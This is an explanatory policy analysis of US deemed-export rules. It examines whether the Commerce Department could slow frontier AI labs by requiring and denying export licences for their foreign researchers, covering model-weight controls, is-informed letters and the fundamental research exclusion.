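# Deemed-export licences for foreign staff as a way to slow frontier AI labs

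## What is a deemed export, and whom does the rule cover?

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. US law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, so it needs a government licence whenever sending the same technology there would need one. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that defence contractors, chipmakers, aerospace firms and research universities have been subject to this rule for decades.

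The frontier AI labs, meaning the companies that build the most capable models (Anthropic and OpenAI among them), recruit heavily from abroad. Export law therefore already affects what some of their staff may see at work, and officials could use it to slow the labs. If officials required licences for a lab's foreign researchers and then denied the applications or left them undecided, those researchers would lose access to the controlled part of the work, and the lab would have to continue it without them. How much this would slow a lab, and with what drawbacks, depends first on the wording of the rule.

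### The regulations and the control list

The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the EAR and decides licence applications. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, makes nearly everything in the United States "subject to the EAR", along with every item of US origin anywhere in the world. "Item" includes software and technology as well as goods. Most of these items can be exported without a licence. Being subject to the EAR only puts an item within BIS's jurisdiction, and any licence requirement comes from elsewhere in the regulations.

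The licence requirement usually comes from the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems, with computers as category 4. Each category has five groups, lettered A to E, of which D is software and E is technology. Every entry has a classification number, the ECCN. For example, 3E001 is a technology entry in category 3, electronics. An exporter uses the entry and a chart of countries to work out which destinations need a licence. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and seldom needs a licence. In guidance from 2006, however, BIS told companies that even EAR99 technology needed one if the recipient was a Cuban national.

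BIS can also require a licence without relying on the list, by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter that covers specified transactions. It doesn't have to publish a rule first. It used this power in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could access two of its models.

### Technology, source code and release

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, a company that releases or transfers technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it. The section treats the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency" as the destination. The statutory definition of "export" in ECRA, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 4801. Definitions*, also includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, so the concept no longer rests on BIS's regulations alone.

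BIS's *Part 772*, the EAR's glossary, defines "technology" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, or to operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish one. The information can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, manuals, conversation and whatever a visitor can learn by looking. Information that does not fit the definition falls outside the EAR.

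Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, before it is converted into object code, the form a machine runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, so a foreign employee can run a compiled program in a US office without triggering the rule, as long as nobody shows her its source code. At an AI lab, the scripts that set up a training run are source code. An engineer's explanation of why the last run failed and how to fix it can count as technology if it concerns a controlled item.

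Under section 734.15, a "release" happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item, visual or otherwise, reveals technology or source code, or when technology or source code is exchanged orally or in writing. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rulemaking that produced the present text, explains that a brief look at an item does not necessarily release the technology needed to make it, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. If a researcher's login gives her access to a folder of controlled code, nothing is released to her until she reads the code or a colleague explains the method to her.

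If someone uses a password to retrieve controlled technology from a database, BIS regards that person as the cause of the release, not the colleague who stored the material there. This applies even if the person didn't know the material was controlled. Giving someone a password while knowing that it will lead to an unlicensed release requires the same authorisation as giving them the technology.

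It is less clear whether the rule covers people who only use a model. A customer who sends a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's architecture, source code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology, but accepts that direct access to the weights probably is a release. The researchers whose absence would slow a lab most read the code, discuss the methods and in some cases handle the weights, so the rule's coverage is least in doubt for the staff a government would have to target.

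The most important kinds of information outside the EAR are what a company has published and what arises from fundamental research, meaning research intended for open publication. The EAR also does not cover patents, university catalogue courses or non-proprietary descriptions of systems.

### Who is a foreign person

BIS treats an individual as a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a "protected individual" under immigration law. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* name refugees and people with political asylum as protected. Foreign governments and companies or other bodies organised abroad are also foreign persons.

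The rule applies regardless of visa type. BIS lists students, tourists, scholars, researchers, businesspeople, diplomats and airline staff among the people it covers. An engineer who has spent twelve years in California on successive work visas is still a foreign person. People remain foreign persons until they are granted a green card, citizenship or protection, even if they have an application pending.

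BIS tells employers that "The EAR does not regulate employment matters", and a company may hire any foreign national who has permission to work in the United States. A foreign employee's mere presence in a laboratory does not require a licence either. BIS regulates what these employees see because it knows of no more effective way to disclose design know-how than working side by side. If it denies a licence, the researcher can stay on the payroll but is shut out of particular files, meetings and conversations. How much of the job remains depends on how much of the lab's work is controlled.

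### Which country counts

The rule classifies a person with ties to several countries by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom counts as British for licensing purposes for as long as the UK residency lasts, even when visiting a plant in Germany or the United States. The same person still counts as British if they take UK citizenship and keep their Indian passport.

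BIS deliberately chose not to base the rule on country of birth. It asked for comments on doing so after the Commerce Department's inspector general criticised the deemed-export controls in 2004. The 311 responses opposed the change "almost without exception", according to the notice quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and BIS dropped the idea. BIS (2006) reasoned that a person's choice of country is a better indication of affiliation than "the mere geographical circumstances of birth". It wrote the policy into the text of the EAR ten years later.

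The State Department's separate rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, are stricter on this point. They treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. A release to a former Chinese citizen therefore counts as an export to China, even if that person has since become a citizen of another country.

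The EAR's test can be hard to apply. When BIS published a draft of the current text in 2015, some commenters complained that it is hard to tell whether someone is a "permanent resident" of a foreign country. BIS agreed that the complaint had merit but left the issue unresolved because it was too large for that rulemaking. An employer who is unsure can ask BIS, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

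Birthplace does not affect whether a person needs a licence, but BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) require the applicant to give it, along with every citizenship and foreign permanent residency the person holds. Officials use this background to judge the risk that technology will reach unauthorised users. A Chinese-born Canadian may therefore need no licence to see a technology for which a Chinese citizen would need one. Where Canadians do need a licence, however, that person may still have to account for the connection to China.

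### Four researchers

Take four people at the same lab, with the same job and the same controlled technology on the screen in front of them.

The first is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. She is a foreign person, so releasing technology to her counts as an export to China. If the control list requires a licence to send the technology there, the lab needs one before she sees it. Some licence exceptions in the EAR let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without applying, but Just Security notes that no such exception covers Chinese nationals. If the technology is EAR99, the lab can normally show it to her without a licence.

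Her colleague is also a Chinese citizen but has a green card, so he needs no licence, for China or any other country. When an employee working under a licence receives a green card, the licence immediately becomes unnecessary, so BIS no longer requires the lab to report on that person each year. This is true even if the employee's knowledge, family and contacts in China are the same as before.

The third researcher was born in China, later became a Canadian citizen, and is in the United States on a work visa. BIS guidance uses almost the same example and treats the person as Canadian. He is a foreign person, so a licence could be necessary, but only for technology that needs a licence for Canada, and the control list restricts far less for Canada than for China. If BIS imposes a licence requirement for all destinations, as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did, a Canadian is in the same position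 as a Chinese citizen on an H-1B.

The last is an Iranian with asylum in the United States. As a protected individual she is not a foreign person under the rule, so the lab needs no deemed-export licence for her. An Iranian colleague on a student or work visa would be among the hardest people to clear. Releasing technology to him would count as an export to Iran, and according to BIS's older guidance, Treasury Department sanctions rules can require a licence even for some EAR99 technology. The same applies to an Iranian whose asylum application is pending.

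These results depend more on immigration status than on any plausible measure of risk. The ordinary rule lets a Chinese citizen with a green card see everything, even if the government is worried about leaks to China. A government that wanted to slow a lab would face the same gap, and requiring licences for citizens of more countries would not close it.

### Offices abroad

The deemed-export rule covers releases of technology inside the United States, but other export rules apply abroad, so a lab cannot avoid the rules by moving a researcher to London. Sending technology from San Francisco to a London office is an ordinary export to the United Kingdom, and it needs a licence if that technology is controlled for that destination. If staff in London then show it to an Indian citizen without British residency, that is a "deemed reexport" to India. Section 734.20 of the EAR exempts some deemed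 reexports, including those to regular employees who are nationals only of certain close allies, provided the foreign office was authorised to receive the technology.

### When there is a licence to deny

Licensing can slow a particular researcher only if that person is a foreign person and the technology is controlled for their country. BIS similarly tells employers that they need a licence when they intend to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require one.

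BIS can change what is controlled by adding an entry to the list or sending a letter to one company. It has much less say over who counts as a foreign person, because Congress defined the term in the statute and a different department issues green cards. Once a researcher gets a green card, their lab no longer needs a licence that BIS could deny.

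## Which parts of frontier AI work could be put under licence?

In December 2026, BIS could do very little to slow an AI lab by refusing licences for its foreign researchers, because very little of their work requires one. The control list covers advanced chips and the technology used to design and make them. It has no entry for the code that trains a language model or the methods behind that code, and since November 2026 it has had none for the finished weights either. BIS would first have to create a licence requirement, which it could do in several ways, the fastest being a letter to the company. However, it has deliberately avoided restricting foreign staff in most of its AI and chip rules since 2022.

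### What a researcher handles

Many researchers at a lab spend much of their time on training code, the programs that prepare the data, set up a run and spread it over thousands of chips. No entry on the control list describes general-purpose AI training code, so it is EAR99, and the lab can normally show it to a Chinese citizen without a licence. A few components may be exceptions, since a large code base may well contain encryption software of the kind listed under entry 5D002.

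The same goes for algorithmic know-how, such as the right mix of training data, the settings that keep a large run from failing, and the tricks that get more out of the same chips. This know-how is often unwritten. An engineer's account of how to train a model probably counts as technology, but it is EAR99 technology.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that first put model weights on the export control list, credits "proprietary algorithmic advances" with giving some developers more capable models for the same computing power. BIS still left this know-how uncontrolled. It reasoned that a hostile government with a model's architecture and code could not use the model without the weights, and could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips.

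Licensing access to model weights makes sense if the aim is to keep a finished model out of foreign hands, but licensing access to code and methods would do more to slow a lab. Researchers who can't open the weights file may still be able to write code, plan experiments and read the results, but they would have almost nothing left to do if they couldn't see the code or discuss the method.

Chip designs are the main exception. ECCN 3A090 covers chips above a certain "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. The top tier, 3A090.a, covers chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance is also high enough relative to their area. Other entries cover the technology for developing and producing these chips and the computers built from them, so a company that designs its own AI chips, as Google does, holds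 listed technology. Most model researchers only run jobs on such chips, and they learn little from this about how to make one.

The control list has no category for the outputs of an unreleased model, so BIS would have to classify each one by its content. If a model designs a chip that meets the 3A090 threshold, the design is controlled just as an engineer's would be. The list also has an entry for technology to develop "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences, so some of what a model produces in hacking tests could need a licence. Most output is EAR99 or isn't technology at all. Nobody can classify an output before the model produces it, so outputs are a poor basis for deciding in advance who may work on a project.

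A lab doesn't need a licence to share EAR99 material with foreign staff, unless they are nationals of one of a few embargoed countries. For all other staff, BIS has no application to deny or delay. However slowly it processed a frontier lab's other applications, their work on training code would continue as before.

### The rise and fall of ECCN 4E091

BIS once added model weights to its export control list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, its AI Diffusion Rule created a new entry, ECCN 4E091, for the "parameters" of advanced AI models. BIS defined a parameter as any value learned during training.

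A model counted as advanced if its developer had used at least 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion) computational operations to train it. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. BIS called computing power "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if any emerged. It set the threshold at 10^26 because controlling smaller models would have achieved nothing, since developers had already stored their weights all over the world and foreign companies offered comparable models.

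The entry excluded open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It also excluded modified versions of them if the extra training stayed within 2×10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. A closed model was exempt too if it was less capable than the best open one. The release of a stronger open model would therefore exempt any closed models less capable than it, however much computing power had gone into them.

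For the models that remained, the licence requirement applied to every country. BIS would presume approval for eighteen partners, among them the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Taiwan. It would presume denial for everywhere else, including China, India, Israel and Poland. Under the ordinary deemed-export rule, an Indian citizen on a work visa would have needed a licence to receive the weights of a new frontier model, and BIS would have presumed denial.

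BIS wrote an exemption to prevent this. The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to "persons employed by" organisations headquartered in the United States or one of the eighteen partners, whatever the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen at OpenAI could have kept working directly with the weights without a licence, though the same person would have needed one at the California office of a Chinese company. The broadest control on AI models that BIS has put in a public rule would therefore not have removed any employees from the leading American labs.

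The exemption fits BIS's aims. BIS wanted developers to store the most advanced weights abroad only under tight security, and it wanted the largest chip clusters in countries where theft or diversion was unlikely. It was less concerned with who could see the weights inside a US lab.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply but never had to, because that month the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Some accounts from the following year and a half describe the rule as gone, and others describe it as law that nobody enforced. The second description is more accurate for that period, because an announcement does not remove text from the Code of Federal Regulations. As late as 7 April 2026, BIS's copy of Part 734 still contained a paragraph extending US jurisdiction to 4E091 weights produced abroad.

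BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, "formally rescinds" the AI Diffusion Rule and says it "has never been enforced". BIS kept a few of the rule's provisions but not 4E091, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Closed weights now have no entry on the control list, so they are EAR99 unless BIS has told a particular company otherwise.

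When the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026, the entry for model weights, 4E091, was still in the regulations, but the department relied on other powers. If it had enforced 4E091, the exemption would have protected Anthropic's foreign employees, whereas the letter expressly included them.

### A habit of sparing foreign staff

The exemption in 4E091 had a precedent. In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* required licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, but it excluded deemed exports from the new licence requirement for advanced-computing technology. A US chip company needed a licence to email a controlled design to Shanghai, but this control did not require one for showing the same design to a Chinese engineer in Santa Clara.

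The Commerce Department's inspector general, whose office had already found fault with the deemed-export controls in 2004, also criticised this exclusion. The criticism is hard to answer on security grounds, because BIS knows of no better way to pass on know-how than working side by side, yet it exempted such work for some of the technology it most wanted to keep from China. The exclusion looks more sensible as industrial policy. Chip companies employ many foreign engineers, and a control meant to preserve an American lead could easily have deprived them of some of the people who maintain it.

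In September 2024, BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* added entries for quantum computing, semiconductor and 3D-printing technology. The new controls covered deemed exports, which BIS had excluded two years earlier, but included a general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for, so that companies could keep their existing foreign staff on quantum and advanced-chip work.

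The difference matters because a general licence is easy to withdraw. In the same rule, BIS asked the public what would happen if a deemed-export control applied to the quantum items and BIS removed the general licence, either then or "at a future date". Companies could read that question as a warning that BIS might remove the licence.

The June 2026 letter broke with this practice, but the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, soon narrowed it. On 26 June he exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for one of the two models, Claude Mythos 5.

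None of these exemptions comes from Congress. The deemed-export rule applies unless BIS writes an exemption, so a government that wanted to use licensing to slow the labs could leave the exemption out of its next rule. It could also delete the 2022 exclusion, which would immediately subject technology already on the list to the deemed-export rule. The summary of the November 2026 rule, which changed much else in the chip controls, mentions no such step. Deleting the exclusion would have little effect on the labs' main work, because it would affect the people who design chips and hardly anyone who trains models.

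### Technology, source code or object code?

A new entry for weights would reopen the question of whether they are technology or object code. The only answer in 4E091 was the E in its number, which marks a technology entry. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, so if weights are legally object code, a lab could give the entire file to a foreign employee in its US office without a deemed-export licence. BIS could still require a licence to send the file overseas. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's alert, notes that BIS has long treated the transfer of object code out of the country as an export.

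There is a decent case that weights are object code, or close enough. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order describes object code as "the inscrutable version actually executed by a computer". Weights fit that description, because nobody can learn how the lab chose its data or stabilised the training run by reading billions of numbers. The usual reason for leaving object code out of deemed-export rules also seems to apply, since running a program teaches the user little about how to write it. BIS's Framework began its technical explanation by describing AI models as software programs.

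The EAR's definition of object code doesn't fit model weights well. It covers what a programming system produces when it compiles source code. A training run produces weights by repeatedly adjusting numbers against a mass of data, so they have no human-readable original. Weights are also more useful to their holder than a compiled program normally is. Someone who has them can train the model further, and BIS noted that having them makes it easier to remove the developer's safeguards. That makes weights closer to what the EAR call technology, which is roughly information needed to use or develop something.

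Anyone who classifies weights as technology must also identify an item that they are needed to develop, produce or use. For weights, a fairly natural answer is the program that runs the model, but it is harder to find one for the model as a whole. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June letter, notes that Commerce, for the first time, treated the models themselves as controlled technology, but did not identify any such item. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but according to Mayer Brown it has done so since at least 1996, so the word is unlikely to have been written with AI models like Claude in mind.

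"Technology" seems the better label for model weights, but BIS has adopted it in only one public rule, which it has now withdrawn, and a court could disagree. The government has a weaker case in the separate dispute over whether a customer who uses a model remotely receives a release of anything.

Whether weights count as object code matters less for slowing a lab than it might seem, because BIS could require licences for training code and engineers' conversations either way. Training code is source code on any reading, and an engineer's explanation of a training method is not object code. BIS would first have to bring both under export control.

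### Routes to a new control

The most standard way to put AI work under licence is a rule adding an entry to the control list. Such a rule can take effect quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) skip the public consultation that normally precedes a federal regulation. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), a short rule on an unrelated subject, cites this power to make changes "without prior notice and comment". BIS filed its chip rule on 16 November 2026, and companies had to follow most of it from 19 November. They could comment during the sixty days after that.

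Writing the rule takes much longer than issuing it. BIS worked on the Framework for about a year with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, then gave companies four months to prepare.

The bigger difficulty is describing what the entry covers. Weights were comparatively easy to define by the number of operations used in training, but know-how has no similar measure. An entry for "methods of training advanced AI models" would cover start-ups and chipmakers as well as frontier labs, and much of what it described would be outside the EAR because researchers had already published it. A narrower entry would publicly reveal which unpublished techniques BIS considered important. Source code is somewhat easier to define. BIS could, for instance, cover code written for training runs above a certain size, though the same code often works for smaller runs too.

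#### The temporary category

BIS can use the 0Y521 series to control an item temporarily while it decides whether to give it a permanent entry or return it to EAR99. The Y stands for the product group, so software is listed under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. A listing lasts for one year unless BIS extends it.

BIS has already used the category for AI software. In January 2020 it placed a type of program for analysing satellite images in 0D521 and required a licence for every country except Canada, with immediate effect. It asked for comments afterwards and later extended the control. This precedent shows that BIS can require licences for AI training software immediately and for almost every country.

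The entry for geospatial imagery software shows how narrow a control can be. It covered only programs specially designed to train a particular kind of neural network to recognise objects in geospatial images, and only if they had every one of several listed features. One feature was a graphical interface through which the user picked out examples, so the entry did not cover software that did the same job from a command line. Frontier labs rewrite their training code constantly. If an entry for that code were as specific, a lab's engineers could move the code outside it within weeks, perhaps without trying.

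Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series as a possible next step after the June letter. BIS would publish the technical characteristics of the models that worry it, so every developer would know whether the controls applied to its models. Such an entry would cover models and perhaps their weights. BIS would need a second entry, for the code or the methods, to affect the research itself.

#### Emerging technologies

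Section 4817 of title 50, part of ECRA, requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, through a process involving several agencies. Commerce must then control the technologies identified. It can use interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. Section 4817 was one of the two legal grounds for the June 2026 order.

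The power to impose interim controls would appeal to a government that wants to act quickly, but the identification process must include a period for public comment. Officials must also consider whether other countries are developing the technology and how a control would affect its development in the United States. A control designed to slow American development would be hard to reconcile with that last requirement. The section also covers only technology, so BIS would face the same dispute over object code if it used the section to control weights or whole models.

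#### Letters to one company

An is-informed letter is the quickest instrument, because it binds the company as soon as it arrives. BIS can name a product in the letter rather than draft a definition that works for a whole industry.

The other legal ground for the June order was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. This lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "any item subject to the EAR" where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The phrase covers EAR99 items as well as listed ones. Training code and know-how are normally subject to the EAR but don't require a licence, so BIS could quickly impose that requirement by letter.

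The first limit on section 744.22(b) is that BIS's reason must concern diversion to military intelligence in particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities of Anthropic's models gave BIS some factual basis for this concern, but calls a requirement covering every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, "without precedent". BIS could more easily show a risk of such diversion for a Chinese citizen than for a Canadian.

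A letter also binds only the company that receives it. If BIS wrote to Anthropic alone, OpenAI and Google could keep their foreign researchers at work and would probably try to recruit Anthropic's. To slow frontier AI work as a whole, BIS would have to write to every leading lab at about the same time. That is feasible when there are only a handful of labs, but the letters would then have the effect of a general rule that BIS had not published.

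BIS does not seem to have followed the June letters with any public rule on models. Its November 2026 rule deals with chips and data centres. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", under an executive order on terminology. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes includes the removal of the old control on models but no new one.

It is uncertain how much of a lab's research the June letter could have covered. On the broad reading that Mayer Brown sets out, foreign employees who develop or maintain a company's AI infrastructure could need licences, whether they work in the United States or abroad. On the narrow reading, BIS was worried about the hacking that two finished models could do and was making no claim over AI models in general. To remove that doubt, a letter meant to slow research would have to name the training code and methods for models that don't exist yet.

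## How much does the fundamental research exclusion protect?

If BIS required licences for a lab's unpublished training code and methods, the fundamental research exclusion would probably not exempt them. The exclusion covers research that the researchers are free to publish, and a frontier lab keeps secret the work that puts it ahead of its competitors. University researchers and companies that release their models openly have much better protection. A closed lab could escape the licence requirement by publishing the technology, but then everyone else would have it too, including the countries BIS wanted to keep it from.

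### What the EAR leave out

Two provisions put published information and fundamental research outside the EAR. This makes them stronger than a licence exception, because section 744.22(b), which BIS used for the June 2026 letter, covers only items subject to the EAR. BIS can't use that section to require a licence for either, however it words the letter.

Section 734.7, titled *Published* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the regulations), excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This covers material made available through open libraries, public websites, subscriptions that anyone can buy and conferences that the interested public can attend. It also covers a manuscript that an author has sent to a journal's reviewers, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

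BIS has made exceptions to this. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR, and so do certain files posted online that a machine can use to make a gun. BIS could try to add AI training code or model weights to these exceptions, though the First Amendment would limit how much it could restrict.

Section 734.8 deals with work that researchers haven't published yet. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely in the field, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology or software that arises during such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it.

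Under the exclusion, researchers "intend" to publish something to the extent that they are free to publish it without restriction. If an engineer hopes to write up her method but her employer can forbid it, the exclusion doesn't cover it. For researchers with this freedom, the exclusion covers draft code and conversations in the laboratory as well as the finished paper. That makes it far more useful than section 734.7 to a foreign researcher, who needs to see work in progress.

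Corporate research qualifies for the exclusion on the same terms as academic research. Section 734.8 doesn't mention universities, and one of its notes refers to "a researcher, institution or company" that decides to keep a result to itself.

### The 1985 directive

The exclusion goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985. It was worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military use. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that much technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to this.

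The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) made it policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government was to classify the research, and each agency had to consider whether classification was needed before it awarded a grant. Unclassified research was to be free of restrictions.

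The directive itself would give a frontier lab little help. Its rule on classification applies to federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. Most of a lab's work is proprietary or industrial in this sense. Section 734.8 omits that distinction and doesn't depend on who funds the work, so a privately funded company has a better claim under the regulation than under the directive.

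NSDD-189 also allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and ECRA is a statute. Academics welcomed the directive with relief, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a contemporary article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a closer reading revealed a loophole. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes the directive as "still-current" after four decades, but a researcher whose work BIS questioned would rely on section 734.8, which BIS wrote and last revised in 2016.

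### Five cases

Suppose BIS requires a licence to export the unpublished code, methods and weights of advanced AI models to any country, with no exemption for employees. A Chinese citizen on a visa wants to work on each of the following.

The exclusion most clearly protects university papers. If a doctoral student and her professor are developing a way to train models on less data, and nobody else has a say in what they publish, the student needs no licence to write the code, discuss the results or draft the paper. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it. A company that sponsors the project may briefly delay the paper to protect a patent, or to check that it doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the company supplied. If the sponsor can veto publication of the results, the exclusion no longer applies. Berkeley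 Lab, a federal research laboratory, tells its staff that they also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of the team.

Now suppose a researcher at a frontier lab has written a similar paper, and managers are deciding whether publishing it would help competitors. Section 734.8 permits only a few kinds of prepublication review, and this is not one of them. The company could claim to be a sponsor that is only checking for its own secrets. That might work if the managers were looking for stray details from other projects, because the provision covers information that a sponsor gave the researchers. But here the managers are considering whether to withhold the paper's own results. Until they decide, the lab would probably need a licence before a Chinese colleague could read the draft.

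If a company's managers approve a paper without conditions, the licence requirement ends, because research qualifies for the exclusion once no restrictions on publishing it remain. A foreign colleague can then read the manuscript, but not the code or details that the company has decided to leave out.

If a lab finds a way to stop large training runs from failing and intends to keep it secret, the exclusion doesn't cover the method, because a result becomes subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep it proprietary. The lab might reply that it hasn't decided yet, which must be true of a lot of early research. But if its researchers' contracts already require them to get permission to publish, the researchers have accepted a proprietary restriction and the exclusion never applied.

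Cremean (2025) observes in *AI Export Controls*, a law journal note, that a snippet of training code can contain a mathematical advance that significantly improves a model. An engineer could explain such a snippet to a foreign colleague over lunch, but would need a licence to do so.

Closed weights also fail to qualify, for the same reason. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS called trained weights "valuable intellectual property", partly because the architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reproduce. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order suggests that section 734.7 gave Anthropic a "plausible out", on the grounds that the section covers widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with the section's wording, because a company that only sells access to a model has not made its weights available to anyone.

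Openly released weights count as published under section 734.7 if the company posts them on a public website where anyone may download and share them. BIS exempted such weights from ECCN 4E091, its short-lived control on weights, and described this as its general practice. A company that gave the file only to approved applicants, or forbade them to share it, would have a much weaker claim that the weights were published. Before release, the weights are in the same position as the paper under review, unless the researchers are already free to publish them.

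Releasing a model's weights exempts only the released material from licensing. Cremean notes that developers of open-weight models don't share their training data or source code. A foreign engineer at such a company could therefore study the published weights without a licence but still need one to see how her colleagues had produced them.

Most commercially valuable frontier work doesn't qualify for the exclusion because its value depends on secrecy. A lab can charge for a better model as long as its competitors don't know how to build one, and the restrictions it uses to protect that lead forfeit the exclusion. Foreign staff would still have access to the public tools that labs use. Cremean cites an estimate that as many as 76% of AI codebases contain open-source components, but that figure doesn't measure how much of each codebase is open, and a company's own additions are likely to matter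 most to its lead.

### Publishable research on secret material

The exclusion covers the results of a research project, but not the controlled technology used in it. Under a note to section 734.8, technology subject to the EAR stays subject to them when someone releases it to researchers for use in fundamental research. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* similarly warns staff about proprietary information and software they receive from others. The University of California says that even fundamental research may require a licence if it involves a non-disclosure agreement covering controlled information.

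A lab might lend its unpublished training code to a university group studying why large runs fail, with the group free to publish everything it discovers. A Chinese doctoral student in the group could analyse the findings and co-author the paper without a licence, but if BIS has controlled the code, she would need one to read it. Her supervisor would have to apply for the licence through the university or the lab, or give that part of the project to someone else.

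The same problem would arise inside the labs, even for the teams that publish most. A foreign researcher who studies why a model deceives its users may need to examine the weights of an unreleased model and the code that trained it. Her paper could qualify as fundamental research even though she needed a licence to see the weights and code. Some safety research at a closed lab would therefore slow down along with the research that makes models more capable, unless the lab arranged for citizens and green-card holders to run the experiments.

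### Publishing to escape a licence

If licensing rules stopped a lab's foreign staff from working on a training method, the lab could post the method on its website. The method would then no longer be subject to the EAR, and staff of any nationality could work on it again without a licence from BIS.

BIS might not have to accept this. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, gives posting non-public data on the internet as an example of an export, but concludes that BIS generally cannot use the EAR to restrict the publication of open-source software. It also describes a possible way around the exclusion, through separate rules on what Americans may do to "support" weapons programmes and some foreign military intelligence work. It reports an argument that giving people access to an AI model could sometimes count as unlawful support, even if the software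 was public.

If a lab did publish, the government would be worse off than with no control at all. Chinese developers would get a method they might otherwise have had to steal or rediscover. Every other American lab would get it too, and could discuss it freely with its own foreign staff. This would help the labs that were behind catch up, which officials trying to slow frontier AI would not want.

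A lab would probably not publish its best methods just to keep its foreign staff working on them. It has more reason to publish methods that its competitors already know or are about to discover. Publishing one method also doesn't exempt the next one, which researchers may already be developing. To exempt work in progress, the lab would have to let its researchers publish freely from the start, and few companies could do that with the methods behind their main product.

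A lab could set up an open group in which foreign staff were free to publish, and reserve its secret work for citizens and green-card holders. The foreign researchers would keep their jobs and probably do useful science, but the lab would lose their help with its next model. From the government's point of view, the licence requirement would then have succeeded in slowing the lab.

Deemed-export licensing would have little effect on universities and open-weight developers, except where they relied on a closed lab's secrets. Open-weight developers also seem to face less federal review. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models apparently left out open-weight ones, possibly because the administration wanted American companies to release more of them.

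The government has kept the option of changing its policy on open weights. BIS based its exemption for them partly on a 2024 report from the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency. The NTIA recommended that officials monitor the risks of open models, compare them with set thresholds and reconsider the policy if the risks became significant.

### Universities and the future of the exclusion

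COGR, an association of more than 225 research universities, medical centres and institutes, didn't mention the fundamental research exclusion in its March 2025 comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan (COGR, 2025). It asked for federal policy that supports academic research on every aspect of AI, with consistent rules across agencies and regulation tailored to specific risks.

In its comments to BIS on quantum technology, COGR strongly supported keeping the fundamental research exclusion and argued that a special deemed-export licensing policy for quantum research could complicate compliance unnecessarily. Universities would presumably make the same case against a special policy for AI.

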